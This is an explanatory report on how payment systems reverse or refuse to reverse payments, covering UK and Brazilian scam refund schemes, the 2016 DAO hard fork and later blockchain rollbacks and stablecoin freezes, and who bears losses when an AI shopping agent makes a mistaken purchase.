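Instant transfers are as final as wires but are used for everyday sums. The Clearing House, which large banks own, opened its RTP service in 2017, and the Federal Reserve opened FedNow in 2023. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*, both services run around the clock, settle payments immediately and make them irrevocable. The payer's bank always sends the money, and a shop cannot pull it from an account as it does with a card.

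The rules of both services refer to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so consumers keep its protection against unauthorised transfers. If a thief breaks into an account and sends $2,000 by FedNow, the customer's bank has to restore most or all of the money to the customer. The payment remains final and the thief's bank does not have to return anything, so the customer's bank bears the loss if it can't recover the money.

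This protection covers only unauthorised transfers, which someone other than the consumer must initiate. Aguilar (2024), a law firm associate, distinguishes fraud, in which a thief gets into the account, from a scam, in which the thief tricks the customer into sending money. A customer who sends $2,000 to someone posing as a landlord has authorised the payment, so the bank generally owes nothing. But a customer who gives an impostor the account password may still be protected if the impostor sends the money.

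### Britain makes the banks repay

Britain, unlike the United States, requires that scam victims be repaid. Its Faster Payments system has moved money almost instantly since 2008, and UK consumers lost £460 million to authorised push payment scams in 2023. From 2019 a voluntary code asked banks to repay victims, and those that signed it returned 68% of losses in 2023, compared with 17% at most other firms. Repayment became mandatory on 7 October 2024.

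Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, sets out the rules for repaying victims of bank transfer scams. The victim's bank must normally repay within five business days, and the bank that received the money owes it half. The victim's bank may withhold the first £100, although Which?'s *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* notes that some banks waive or halve this. The upper limit is £85,000, cut from the regulator's original £415,000 after industry pressure, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Banks can refuse to repay customers who ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, but they can't refuse on that ground, or withhold the £100, if a vulnerability made the scam harder for the customer to resist.

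Suppose a customer sends £5,000 to a criminal posing as a builder. With the full £100 deduction, the customer gets £4,900 back and each bank pays £2,450. The payment is still final, so the criminal keeps the £5,000 unless the receiving bank can freeze it. Because the scheme takes nothing from the recipient, an honest builder who receives £5,000 the same day can count on keeping the money.

The scheme also excludes disputes over the quality of goods and services. A customer who pays a real builder for poor work has to take it up with the builder, whereas a cardholder can seek a chargeback. The scheme does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

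### The first results

In the scheme's first 18 months, banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days. However, nearly a third of the roughly 438,300 claims customers made fell outside the scheme.

Frontier Economics counted all confirmed bank transfer scams, including those the scheme does not cover, and found that victims recovered a much lower share of their losses, 65% in the first year, up from 54% before. The share ranged from 21% to 94% among firms, partly because they recorded cases differently. The 65% figure is more useful to a victim who doesn't yet know whether their claim will qualify.

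More surprisingly, scams declined. Losses, counted by the date of the scam, were about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. Because the rule applied to every bank at the same time, the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison, so they looked at which firms changed most. The five that had received the highest share of scam payments cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest share cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, which probably explains part of this. But receiving banks had previously paid almost nothing when criminals opened accounts with them, and many told the evaluators that they had strengthened their checks because of the new liability.

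UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts investment and romance scams, which victims may take months or years to recognise. The banks have an interest in showing that the scheme works less well than the regulator believes, but Frontier Economics agrees with them on this point and says it can't yet judge investment scams.

Some of the crime may also have shifted to payments abroad, which the scheme does not cover. Losses to scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The evaluators put the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, after subtracting £44 million to £56 million in extra costs to the banks. If the scheme caused the whole increase in foreign scams, and if slowly reported scams fell as much as the others, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators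 still think the true benefit is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the scheme. That is plausible, but a stronger argument for the scheme is that victims get more of their money back.

Critics had warned that customers would become careless or invent scams. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution and well under 1% as false, although some banks suspected more false claims than they could prove. These figures are reassuring, but they are weak evidence of how people behave when they expect to be repaid, because only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed when the regulator surveyed them in January 2025.

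The UK government has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reason to suspect a scam and need to contact the customer, according to its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on changes to the reimbursement rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

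### Brazil tries to catch the money

Brazil chose to try to recover the money from the recipient's account instead of making banks repay it. Its central bank launched the instant payment system Pix, which most Brazilians now use, in November 2020 and added a special return mechanism a year later. A victim of fraud has 80 days to report a payment. The victim's bank alerts the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever remains in the account. The two banks have up to seven days to assess the claim. If they agree that it was fraud, the money goes back within 96 hours.

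The mechanism reverses a payment that the system otherwise treats as final, and the recipient bears the loss. It covers fraud and technical failures at a bank, but not disputes with a merchant or payments that the sender entered incorrectly.

Brazil's refund mechanism can return only money that banks can still find. If a victim sends 3,000 reais and reports the fraud the next morning, the thief may have left 50 in the account. The victim then gets 50 reais, while a British victim in the same position would get nearly everything. For the first few years the mechanism covered only the account that received the payment, and thieves learned to move the money on within minutes. The central bank has since extended it. Customers have been able to report fraud in their bank's app without speaking to anyone since October 2025, and banks have had to trace the money through later accounts and freeze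 it there since February 2026. This improves the victim's chances, but someone several transfers away from the fraud can now have money frozen that they received in what looked like an ordinary payment.

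## What did the 2016 DAO hard fork reverse, and have blockchains done it again?

The July 2016 hard fork moved about 12 million ether from the accounts where The DAO's money had ended up, including the thief's, to one where investors could collect it. The theft stayed in Ethereum's records. Nobody had to trace the money from account to account, as Brazil's banks now do, because the fund's rules had kept the thief from spending any of it for more than a month.

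Later victims have rarely had their losses reversed. Ethereum has rejected two large requests for another reversal, one after a theft of about $1.5 billion. The operators of smaller blockchains, who can agree more quickly, have seized stolen tokens, and in August 2026 the operators of one deleted nearly two hours of its history. The companies that issue dollar tokens now freeze far larger sums.

### The flaw and the waiting period

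The DAO was a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under rules written in its code. Investors sent it ether and received tokens, which gave them votes on the projects it would finance. The fund had no directors, and its guiding principle was "code is law". It raised about 11.5 million ether in May 2016, worth some $150 million and around 14% of all the ether in existence, according to *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a study by the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

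An investor who wanted to leave The DAO had to split off into a "child DAO", a new fund running the same code, and take a share of the ether there. The program sent the ether before it updated the investor's balance, and on 17 June an attacker exploited this flaw. *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over the notes before it reduces the balance. If an account is entitled to 100 ether, the attacker's program receives the 100 and requests it again before The DAO can record the withdrawal. After twenty rounds it has 2,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, worth $50 million to $60 million at the time.

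The stolen ether was now in a child DAO, an account that everyone could see, and the thief had to follow the rules for child DAOs. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's best-known founder, told users the same day that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*). Even then the thief could only begin the withdrawal process, which required a further voting period.

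Sirer, then a computer science professor at Cornell, had published a warning about The DAO three weeks before the theft. He had first worried about the waiting periods because they made it so hard for honest investors to leave, but without them a reversal would not have been practical.

### Do nothing, freeze or fork

Some people thought the ether should stay where it was. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, took the fund's motto literally. The writer claimed to have read the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether", as Fortune (2016) quoted it. A court might not have accepted this argument. Under the test that Singapore's judges later applied in B2C2, the attacker's knowledge that nobody had meant to offer those payments would matter a great deal.

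From 21 June, while the debate continued, a group of volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same flaw to drain the rest of the fund, about 8.1 million ether, into their own child DAOs before another thief could take it. This protected roughly 70% of the money. They could have attacked the thief's child DAO in the same way, but the thief could have attacked back, and BitMEX points out that two scripts could have gone on splitting funds forever.

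Ethereum's developers first proposed a freeze through a soft fork, a change that makes updated computers reject some transactions that the old rules allow. Miners, who then ran the computers that added each new block of transactions to the ledger, would decide whether it took effect. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) describes the vote. Each block had a limit on computation, about 4.7 million units, which miners could raise or lower slightly. The freeze would begin if supporters brought the limit to 4 million or less by a certain block, due around 30 June. Miners who did nothing counted as opponents.

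The freeze was crude because it would have blocked every child DAO, including those of investors who had left legitimately, until a later update exempted them. But it reversed no transactions, and miners could lift it at any time. Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog that had followed the fund closely, reported that the community had "spoken resoundingly" in favour of the freeze.

Someone then found a flaw in the freeze. Miners had to run a transaction to learn whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, they had to discard it without collecting a fee. Anyone could therefore make miners do unlimited unpaid work and crowd out other people's transactions. *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) rated both the likelihood and the severity of such an attack as high. The developers dropped the freeze two days before it was due to take effect, leaving a choice between a hard fork and doing nothing.

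### A vote with a turnout of 5.5%

On 15 July the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the network, published the plan for a fork on 20 July. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide. The developers would instead ask the holders of ether, whose votes were weighted by how much they held.

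Voters had about a day to decide on the fork. Holders of 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence took part, and 87% of the vote, counted by ether, favoured the fork. A quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address. Without that address, the majority would still have been about 84%. All the votes in favour together represented less than 5% of the ether in existence.

The vote was not binding. It decided only the default setting in Geth, the foundation's Ethereum software, and users who disagreed could switch the fork off. The default still mattered, because most people never change default settings. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 85% of miners followed the fork when it took effect on 20 July. The decision lay with these miners and with the exchanges and users who accepted their version of the ledger.

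### What the fork changed

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the technical record of the fork, calls the fork an "irregular state change". Ether normally moves only when its owner, or the program that holds it, sends it. At block 1,920,000, the updated software took all the ether out of more than 100 listed accounts, including the thief's and the Robin Hood group's, and credited it to a new refund contract. The rules for ordinary transactions stayed the same.

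The fork gave investors their ether back without restoring the ledger to its earlier state. The ledger still records the theft, followed a month later by a transfer that the thief never approved, and payments that other people made between 17 June and 20 July stood. The fork was therefore narrower than the full rollback described in some press accounts, including Fortune's report on the split (2016). It could return the ether cleanly because no outsider had received the stolen money. Share trades are usually harder to cancel cleanly because outsiders have already received some of what was traded.

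Anyone who held the fund's tokens could then exchange 100 of them for 1 ether, even if they had bought the tokens after the theft. An investor who had paid 100 ether for 10,000 tokens and sold them in the panic for 60 would have lost 40 ether, while the buyer could claim 100. A stock exchange officer who cancels a bad sale returns the shares to the seller, but the refund contract had no way to return tokens to investors who had sold in the panic.

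Investors collected about 4.5 million ether on the first day, and by November 2017 they had withdrawn 97.3% of the total. Some ether remained unclaimed, including overpayments made late in the original sale. Six volunteers held the keys for nearly a decade, according to Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source software. In early 2026 they decided to put about 75,000 unclaimed ether, by then worth more than $220 million, into a fund for Ethereum's security, DL News reported.

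### The ledger that kept the theft

A minority of miners kept adding blocks to the old ledger, where the theft was not reversed. That ledger became Ethereum Classic, whose currency is ETC, while the forked ledger kept the name Ethereum. Buterin (2016) explained to users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount of both currencies.

Ethereum and Ethereum Classic had the same accounts and accepted the same signatures, so a transaction signed for one was also valid on the other. If a user sent 10 ether to an exchange on Ethereum, a stranger could copy the signed transaction to Ethereum Classic, and the user's 10 ETC would go to the exchange as well. To prevent this, users had to separate their balances with a special contract until Ethereum Classic changed its transaction format in January 2017.

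The thief kept the stolen coins on the old ledger, which became known as Ethereum Classic. After the waiting periods ended, the thief moved about 3.6 million ETC out of the child DAO on 6 September 2016, and sent 1,000 of them to a fund for Ethereum Classic's developers. By November 2017 the thief's ETC was worth $66.6 million, about the same as or slightly more than the stolen ether was worth on the day of the theft.

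The volunteers still controlled the other 70% of the money on that ledger. In August 2016 they tried to sell some of it for ether and other currencies without telling anybody. Two exchanges froze most of the funds, and two days later the volunteers announced that they would return the ETC to investors instead. An investor who had put 100 ether into The DAO could therefore end up with 100 ether and roughly 70 ETC. This was a good deal for a while, since the price of ETC reached a third of ether's soon after exchanges began to list it.

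### The dispute over the fork

Supporters of the fork had a good answer to the complaint that it took property away. The money had not moved, so reversal hurt no one who had bought something from the thief or lent to him. Leaving about 4% of all ether with an anonymous attacker also looked dangerous for the network, particularly because its developers planned to give large holders a role in running it. Anyone who objected could stay on the old ledger and keep all their coins, which is more than a trader gets when a stock exchange cancels a sale. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), a venture investor's blog post written that week, called such forks inevitable in this business.

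Opponents replied that a ledger is only worth having if nobody can edit it. If a majority could take back a thief's ether, they argued, it could take back anyone's, and governments would soon ask it to. Investors had also been told that the code was final, and had expected to profit on those terms. Other people had lost ether to faulty programs, and no fork had restored it.

That last complaint is the hardest to answer. The DAO got help partly because it held so much ether and partly because influential people in Ethereum knew about it. Its volunteer curators, who screened proposals, included Buterin and several other leading Ethereum developers. BitMEX's list shows how closely the fund and the foundation overlapped. Quoine and the London Metal Exchange also had an interest in the trades they cancelled, but they had a written rule to argue about, while Ethereum had none before or after the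 fork.

The fear that the fork would lead to more reversals has proved less justified, at least on Ethereum, which has not made another, though some other networks have made reversals of their own.

Sirer, who celebrated the fork with Buterin, calls the episode painful and deeply divisive, and puts Ethereum Classic's market value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. The low value does not settle the argument about finality, because the foundation's developers, the name and most applications went to the forked ledger. Ethereum Classic would probably have struggled however much people valued an unedited history.

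Ethereum Classic's small size also made its history easier to change. Someone who controls more than half of a network's mining power can spend coins, wait for the recipient to deliver something, and then replace the recent blocks with a version in which the payment never happened. Attackers stole about $1.1 million from Ethereum Classic this way in January 2019, and they repeated the attack several times in August 2020, when exchanges lost more than $7 million. A ledger's finality depends on how much it would cost to rewrite, even if its users believe it should never be changed.

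### Seven cases compared

The later cases differ mainly in how far the money had travelled and how many people had to agree.

| Case | Response | Who decided | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Balances moved by hard fork | Miners, after a vote of ether holders | 33 days | Full refund on the forked ledger |
| Parity wallets, 2017–18 | Refused | Ether holders and developers | About 6 months | Nothing recovered |
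| Bybit, February 2025 | Refused | Developers, without a vote | Days | About 3% frozen |
| Cetus on Sui, May 2025 | Freeze, then forced transfer | The network's validators | Hours to freeze, a week to the vote | About $162m of $223m |
| Flow, December 2025 | Rollback proposed and dropped | The network's foundation, under pressure | About 2 days | About $3.9m had already left |
| Cronos, August 2026 | Full rollback | The network's validators | Halted in under 2 hours | $111.2m of $120.4m |
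| Binance, October 2026 | Freezes | Token issuers, one by one | 37 minutes and up | About $2.7bn of $6.36bn frozen |

### Two refusals on Ethereum

Parity, a company led by the Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, made software for wallets that need several people's signatures. Hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program. In November 2017 a user discovered that the program had no owner, made himself its owner, and deleted it, apparently without meaning to do much harm. This froze the wallets' 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million.

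In one way this was an even better case for reversal than The DAO. No thief held the ether, no buyer had a claim on it, and the community had no deadline. A proposal in April 2018 would have restored the deleted program and changed nothing else. In a week-long vote, ether holders rejected it by about 55% to 39%. The developers did not adopt it, and the ether stayed locked.

Several things had changed since 2016. The locked ether was about half a percent of the total, so the network could easily absorb the loss. Wood's next project was the largest victim, which made the rescue look like a favour. People also remembered the split, and Parity said it did not want to cause another. The vote suggests that a reversal people accept as a one-off can make the next one harder to get, even if it has more merit.

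Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion, nearly all in ether, on 21 February 2025. The thieves had tampered with the website its staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed the fraudulent transfer believing it was routine. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support rolling Ethereum back. Tim Beiko, who coordinated the network's core developers, explained why there was no sensible way to do it.

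The DAO's thief had exploited one identifiable program, and the ether was stuck inside it. In the Bybit theft, the transaction was valid and nothing stopped the thieves from moving the money. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that within five days they had converted some of it to bitcoin and other assets, spread across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. A targeted fork would have had to take ether from whoever held it by then, including some ordinary traders. A complete rollback would have cancelled every payment on Ethereum since the theft, but it would not have returned the goods, dollars and bitcoin that people had received in exchange.

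Many other businesses had also come to settle their transactions on Ethereum. Daodu, writing about a different case, points out that Bitcoin and Ethereum have no mathematical protection against a deliberate rewind, but thousands of independent operators around the world would have to agree to one (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*).

### Networks that can agree quickly

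Sui, a newer blockchain, has just over a hundred validators, the operators who approve transactions in place of miners. In May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic error to take about $223 million from Cetus, Sui's largest exchange. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but within hours the validators began refusing all transactions from the attacker's accounts, which trapped the other $162 million.

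A vote on returning the money opened five days after the theft and took about two days. Validators with roughly 91% of the voting power voted yes, and the Sui Foundation abstained. A software update then let the network move the money, without the attacker's signature, to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm. This was much the same operation as the DAO fork, except that a deliberate freeze held the money in place instead of a waiting period. It produced no rival ledger, but it showed users that a small group could block any account overnight.

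Flow is a network built for games and collectibles. On 27 December 2025 an attacker used a flaw in its software to create counterfeit tokens and moved about $3.9 million out. The validators stopped the network. Flow's foundation then ran into trouble when it proposed restarting from a point before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of transactions.

The companies that run bridges objected that nobody had consulted them. A bridge locks tokens on one blockchain and pays out the equivalent on another. If a user had moved $10,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours, a rollback would have erased the transfer on Flow but not on Ethereum, leaving the user with $10,000 on each. A user who had moved money the other way would have lost it on both. The foundation dropped the plan and kept the history. It restricted the accounts that had received counterfeit tokens and had those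 tokens destroyed, which left nearly all other users' transactions intact.

Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, went through with a rollback. On 30 August 2026 an attacker pushed the price of a thinly traded token up about a hundredfold within minutes, then used it as security to borrow $120.4 million (the headline of Daodu's article has a lower figure) from Tectonic, the network's largest lender. Validators halted the network and restarted it from the last block before the attack, removing 10,961 blocks, or about one hour and 54 minutes of activity.

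The validators recovered 92% of the money, but $9.19 million had already reached other blockchains. They also erased every unrelated transaction in the window, so part of the remaining loss fell on people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. Someone who had sold a phone for $300 in tokens that afternoon, for example, would have lost the tokens while the buyer kept the phone. A targeted transfer like the one on Sui would have spared these people, but it takes longer to prepare and works only if the validators can first freeze the stolen money.

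Stopping a network can also help when nothing is reversed. In September 2026 someone took 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid, a smaller network linked to Bitcoin. Liquid's developers shut down its connection to Bitcoin, which made it harder to cash out, and asked exchanges to suspend deposits. According to White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*, a message in the transaction described those responsible as well-meaning security researchers. By 6 September the developers were still trying to reach them.

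### Freezing by the companies that issue dollar tokens

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. AI agents have begun to pay with stablecoins. The issuer of either token can block an address without the agreement of miners or validators, and the token's program then refuses every transfer from that address. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires licensed issuers to be able to freeze and destroy tokens on lawful orders.

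In the largest test so far, on 29 October 2026, thieves emptied the internet-connected wallets of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on ten blockchains, taking about $6.36 billion, most of it in some 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reconstructs the response from the work of two firms that trace cryptocurrency. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main transfer, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. By half past midnight, Tether, Circle and others had stopped about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the stolen funds.

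After the Bybit theft, the comparable figure was about 3 cents. The difference came mainly from the assets involved, not from improvement by the issuers over 20 months. Bybit had lost almost nothing but ether, which has no issuer, while Binance held a great deal of money in tokens that do. Ripple, a payments company, froze its dollar token that night but could do nothing about $296 million in XRP, the currency it is best known for. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin.

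The thieves knew which tokens could be frozen. They sold about $325 million in USDT for ether worth around $285 million, giving up some $40 million to avoid a freeze. The thief who took $12 million from Chainflip, a service for swapping currencies, also switched to ether at once (White, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). Freezing therefore works best when thieves are slow to move the funds. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* reports on 60 attacks studied by the security firm Blockaid. The thieves took a median of 17 minutes to move the funds, so Tether's 37 minutes would have been too late in most cases. Victims got back 0.8% of the $1.18 billion stolen.

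Freezing tokens also doesn't return them, because somebody must still decide who owns them. Binance went to court over this in Abu Dhabi and obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, as DL News reports in *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Such an order has little effect on ether in a thief's private wallet until the ether reaches an exchange that obeys the order.

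Ether can sometimes be seized. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a committee with emergency powers. Just after midnight that same night, the committee forced about $30 million in ether and Arbitrum's own token out of the attacker's wallet. Holders of ether on such a network rely on its committee, much as holders of USDT rely on Tether.

Issuers make these decisions faster than any of the other bodies in this section, and with the fewest safeguards for the person affected. A stock exchange publishes the percentage thresholds it uses to cancel trades, and a card network lets the shop reply before a final ruling. An issuer can act on its own suspicion, and the owner of a wrongly frozen wallet has to persuade the company or go to court. That seems reasonable when $6 billion has been stolen and there is little time to act, but it would be a poor way to handle a dispute about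 a $500 camera.

### Tokens with a dispute window

In 2022, Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed a system closer to a card network. Their design changes the tokens without changing the blockchain. Every transfer would remain reversible for a short time, perhaps a few days, and then become final.

A theft victim would first submit evidence and a deposit and ask a panel of judges, drawn from a larger pool, to freeze the stolen tokens. The judges would have to answer quickly, since a thief can move tokens within minutes. If they agreed, the program would trace the tokens and freeze them wherever they had gone. After a slower hearing in which both sides could present their case, the judges would order the tokens returned or unfreeze them.

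Tracing is easy for a unique token, such as a digital artwork, because it has only one current owner. Tracing a currency is harder. If a thief steals 1,000 tokens, keeps 400 and sends 600 to a second account, the program freezes 400 in the first account and 600 in the second. But the second account may belong to a shop that has just sold the thief a laptop. The freeze would stop the shop from spending the 600 tokens, whereas Lord Mansfield let Miller, the innkeeper with the stolen banknote, have his money.

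The shop can protect itself by waiting for the window to close before it sends the laptop. Exchanges would also have to wait, or thieves would swap reversible tokens for ether and leave the exchanges with frozen tokens. A token that arrived an hour ago would then be worth slightly less than one that arrived last week, which is a drawback for something meant to serve as money. The judges are another weak point, since somebody must choose and pay them, and a thief with $10 million at stake can afford a large bribe.

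The Stanford prototype was meant to start a discussion, and no major token appears to have adopted it. But in September 2025 Heath Tarbert, president of the token issuer Circle, told the Financial Times that the company was looking at whether it could make some payments reversible in cases of fraud while keeping settlement final. The Stanford design suggests that it would be hard to do both, because anyone who wants the money to be final has to wait until the reversal window closes.

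## Who bears the loss when an AI agent makes the wrong payment?

When an agent follows vague instructions badly, the user usually bears the loss, because that complaint fits none of the grounds for a dispute well. Under US law and Visa's rules, someone who gives an agent a card and a task has generally authorised what the agent then buys. American Express has promised to cover mistakes by agents registered with it, but its conditions are open to interpretation. Stablecoin payments have no dispute process.

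### The flight to Denver

*Who Pays to Unwind It*, by the web-agent company TinyFish, describes an agent that is told to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" and books the wrong flight. Suppose a customer has a meeting in Denver at 10 a.m. on a Friday. She asks the agent for a flight there that day within those limits but doesn't mention the meeting. The agent pays $420 for a non-refundable ticket on a flight that lands at 3 p.m.

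US rules generally require airlines to let people who book at least a week ahead either cancel for free within 24 hours or hold a fare for 24 hours without paying. The customer sees the booking on the third day. She asks her bank for a chargeback, and the bank checks her complaint against Visa's grounds for one.

| Ground | What must have gone wrong | The Denver flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone used the card without authority | She gave the agent the card and the task |
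| Authorisation | The merchant lacked the bank's approval | The bank approved $420 |
| Processing error | A wrong amount, a duplicate charge or similar | The airline charged the advertised fare once |
| Not received | The merchant failed to deliver | The airline has a seat for her |
| Not as described | The purchase differs from its description | The flight runs as advertised |
| Cancelled purchase | The merchant hid its refund policy or ignored it | The airline displayed the policy, but only the agent saw it |

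Her best argument comes from the last row. If a shop must disclose its refund policy to the buyer, she can say nobody disclosed it to her. The airline will answer that it showed the policy to whoever was buying and could not reach anyone else. The airline probably has the better case, since a customer who sent an assistant to the ticket counter could hardly complain that the clerk told only the assistant. Its case would be weaker if it hid the policy where an agent would not find it.

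*Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute*, an article in the trade magazine The Green Sheet, sums up the complaint as "I didn't want that". Its example is an agent that automatically renews a subscription. Nobody stole the card, the merchant may have made no mistake, and the agent may have acted as authorised.

She could also lie and tell the bank that she never bought the ticket. That claim is more believable than it would have been before agents, because her agent made the purchase. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, warns merchants to expect buyers who dislike an agent's choice to report it as a failed delivery.

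One instruction can also lead to several purchases. In an example from Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a user asks for a trip to Miami under $700 and a carry-on bag, and the agent books flights and a hotel and orders the bag. If the flight is wrong, the hotel booking may be worthless, but the hotel has its own refund terms and has done nothing wrong. Each chargeback concerns a single payment, so the user cannot dispute the trip as a whole.

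### When has the user authorised a payment?

US law treats debit and credit cards differently, though the Denver customer loses under both. Goodwin explains that for debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E presumes that a consumer who gives an agent her credentials has authorised its payments, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, gives the example of a consumer who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. She probably has no claim for an unauthorised transfer, because she authorised the agent's access to her account.

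FBT Gibbons calls this an accidental gap in the law. Lawmakers had assumed that a consumer either approved a payment or didn't, but a user of an agent approves a task and may never see the individual payment. Goodwin considers the question between customer and bank largely settled, and expects the serious disputes to be between the customer and the company that provides the agent. The two firms disagree more about whether the outcome is fair than about what the outcome is.

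Credit-card law protects the cardholder somewhat better. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the agent may buy on her behalf, and it arguably covers an agent that oversteps its instructions. But the law also lets her dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. That may help with the filter, because she can refuse the parcel. It does little for the flight, because the airline is ready to carry her as agreed.

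Businesses have less protection than consumers. For wires and commercial payment orders, a company and its bank may agree on a security procedure, such as a code that must accompany each order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. If a company's agent has the code and wires $50,000 to a supplier's old account, the company has to try to recover the money from whoever received it. Cards with spending limits only partly solve the problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within the limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. An agent with $10,000 to spend on office software could spend all of it on a program the company already owns.

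The customer may still have a claim against the agent's provider for breaking its contract or exceeding the authority she gave it. According to Goodwin, no statute deals with this directly, so a court would look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user can argue that a ticket has to be usable, even if the instructions didn't say so.

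That argument is weaker for the Denver flight, which someone with no meeting that morning could have used. The $420 is also too small to sue over. A customer with a 40% chance of recovering it can expect $168 from a claim, less than most lawyers charge for an hour.

### What the card networks cover

Visa added rules for agents to its public rulebook in April 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April. A company that offers purchasing through agents must register with Visa, verify its users' identity, and get their consent before it creates a token, which is a substitute card number for the agent to use. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, Visa ties these tokens to specific authorised agents and gives agent purchases their own identifiers so that banks can assess their risk separately.

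According to TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, the agent may act only on criteria that the cardholder has defined, and the payment instructions must have a disclosed expiry date. The provider must keep each order confirmation, listing the goods, total price, currency and merchant's contact details, for at least 120 days.

These records may not last long enough. Suppose that on 10 January an agent books a flight departing on 10 July. If the 120-day retention period runs from the booking, the provider may delete the confirmation on 10 May. If the airline fails to operate the flight, the customer's 120 days to file a dispute start in July and run into November.

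The rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. The cardholder keeps the ordinary grounds for a chargeback. If the airline cancels the Denver flight and refuses a refund, the customer can dispute the charge as if she had bought the ticket herself. But the clause makes it very hard to argue that an agent's poor choice was fraud.

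These rules already apply to live Visa purchases. On 2 July 2026, Visa announced that agents had bought from four European merchants in travel, retail and e-commerce, using cards from more than 30 issuers. TinyFish later reported that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide had a category for an agent that misread its instructions. Visa itself has described disputes in which the customer's intention and the merchant's processing both look valid but something goes wrong between them.

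Mastercard's Agent Pay programme has registered agents, tokens for agents and consumer controls. But Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so a bank has to decide a dispute over an agent's payment using rules written for other situations. Under those rules, either the customer takes part at the moment of payment, or the merchant charges a stored card under an earlier agreement with the customer, as a gym does every month. The Denver customer's payment fits neither description, because she was absent when her agent paid and may never have dealt with that airline before.

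The difference also affects who pays for fraud, because an online shop usually avoids the loss only if the customer's bank has confirmed the buyer's identity. When an agent buys, the bank's system may detect that the request comes from a data centre and that nobody is typing, and send a code to the customer's phone. The agent can't enter the code, so the purchase fails. A shop that skips the check to save the sale risks bearing the fraud loss itself. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to solve this with digital signatures that identify the agent, the customer and the payment details.

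American Express went further in April 2026, promising to "protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", subject to terms and conditions, according to a press release quoted by Payments Dive. The customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a verified record of what the customer asked for. The company's page *The next generation of commerce* introduced the cover with the words "In the future", and the specification for registering agents was still under development at the launch. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the launch that few people were yet buying through agents.

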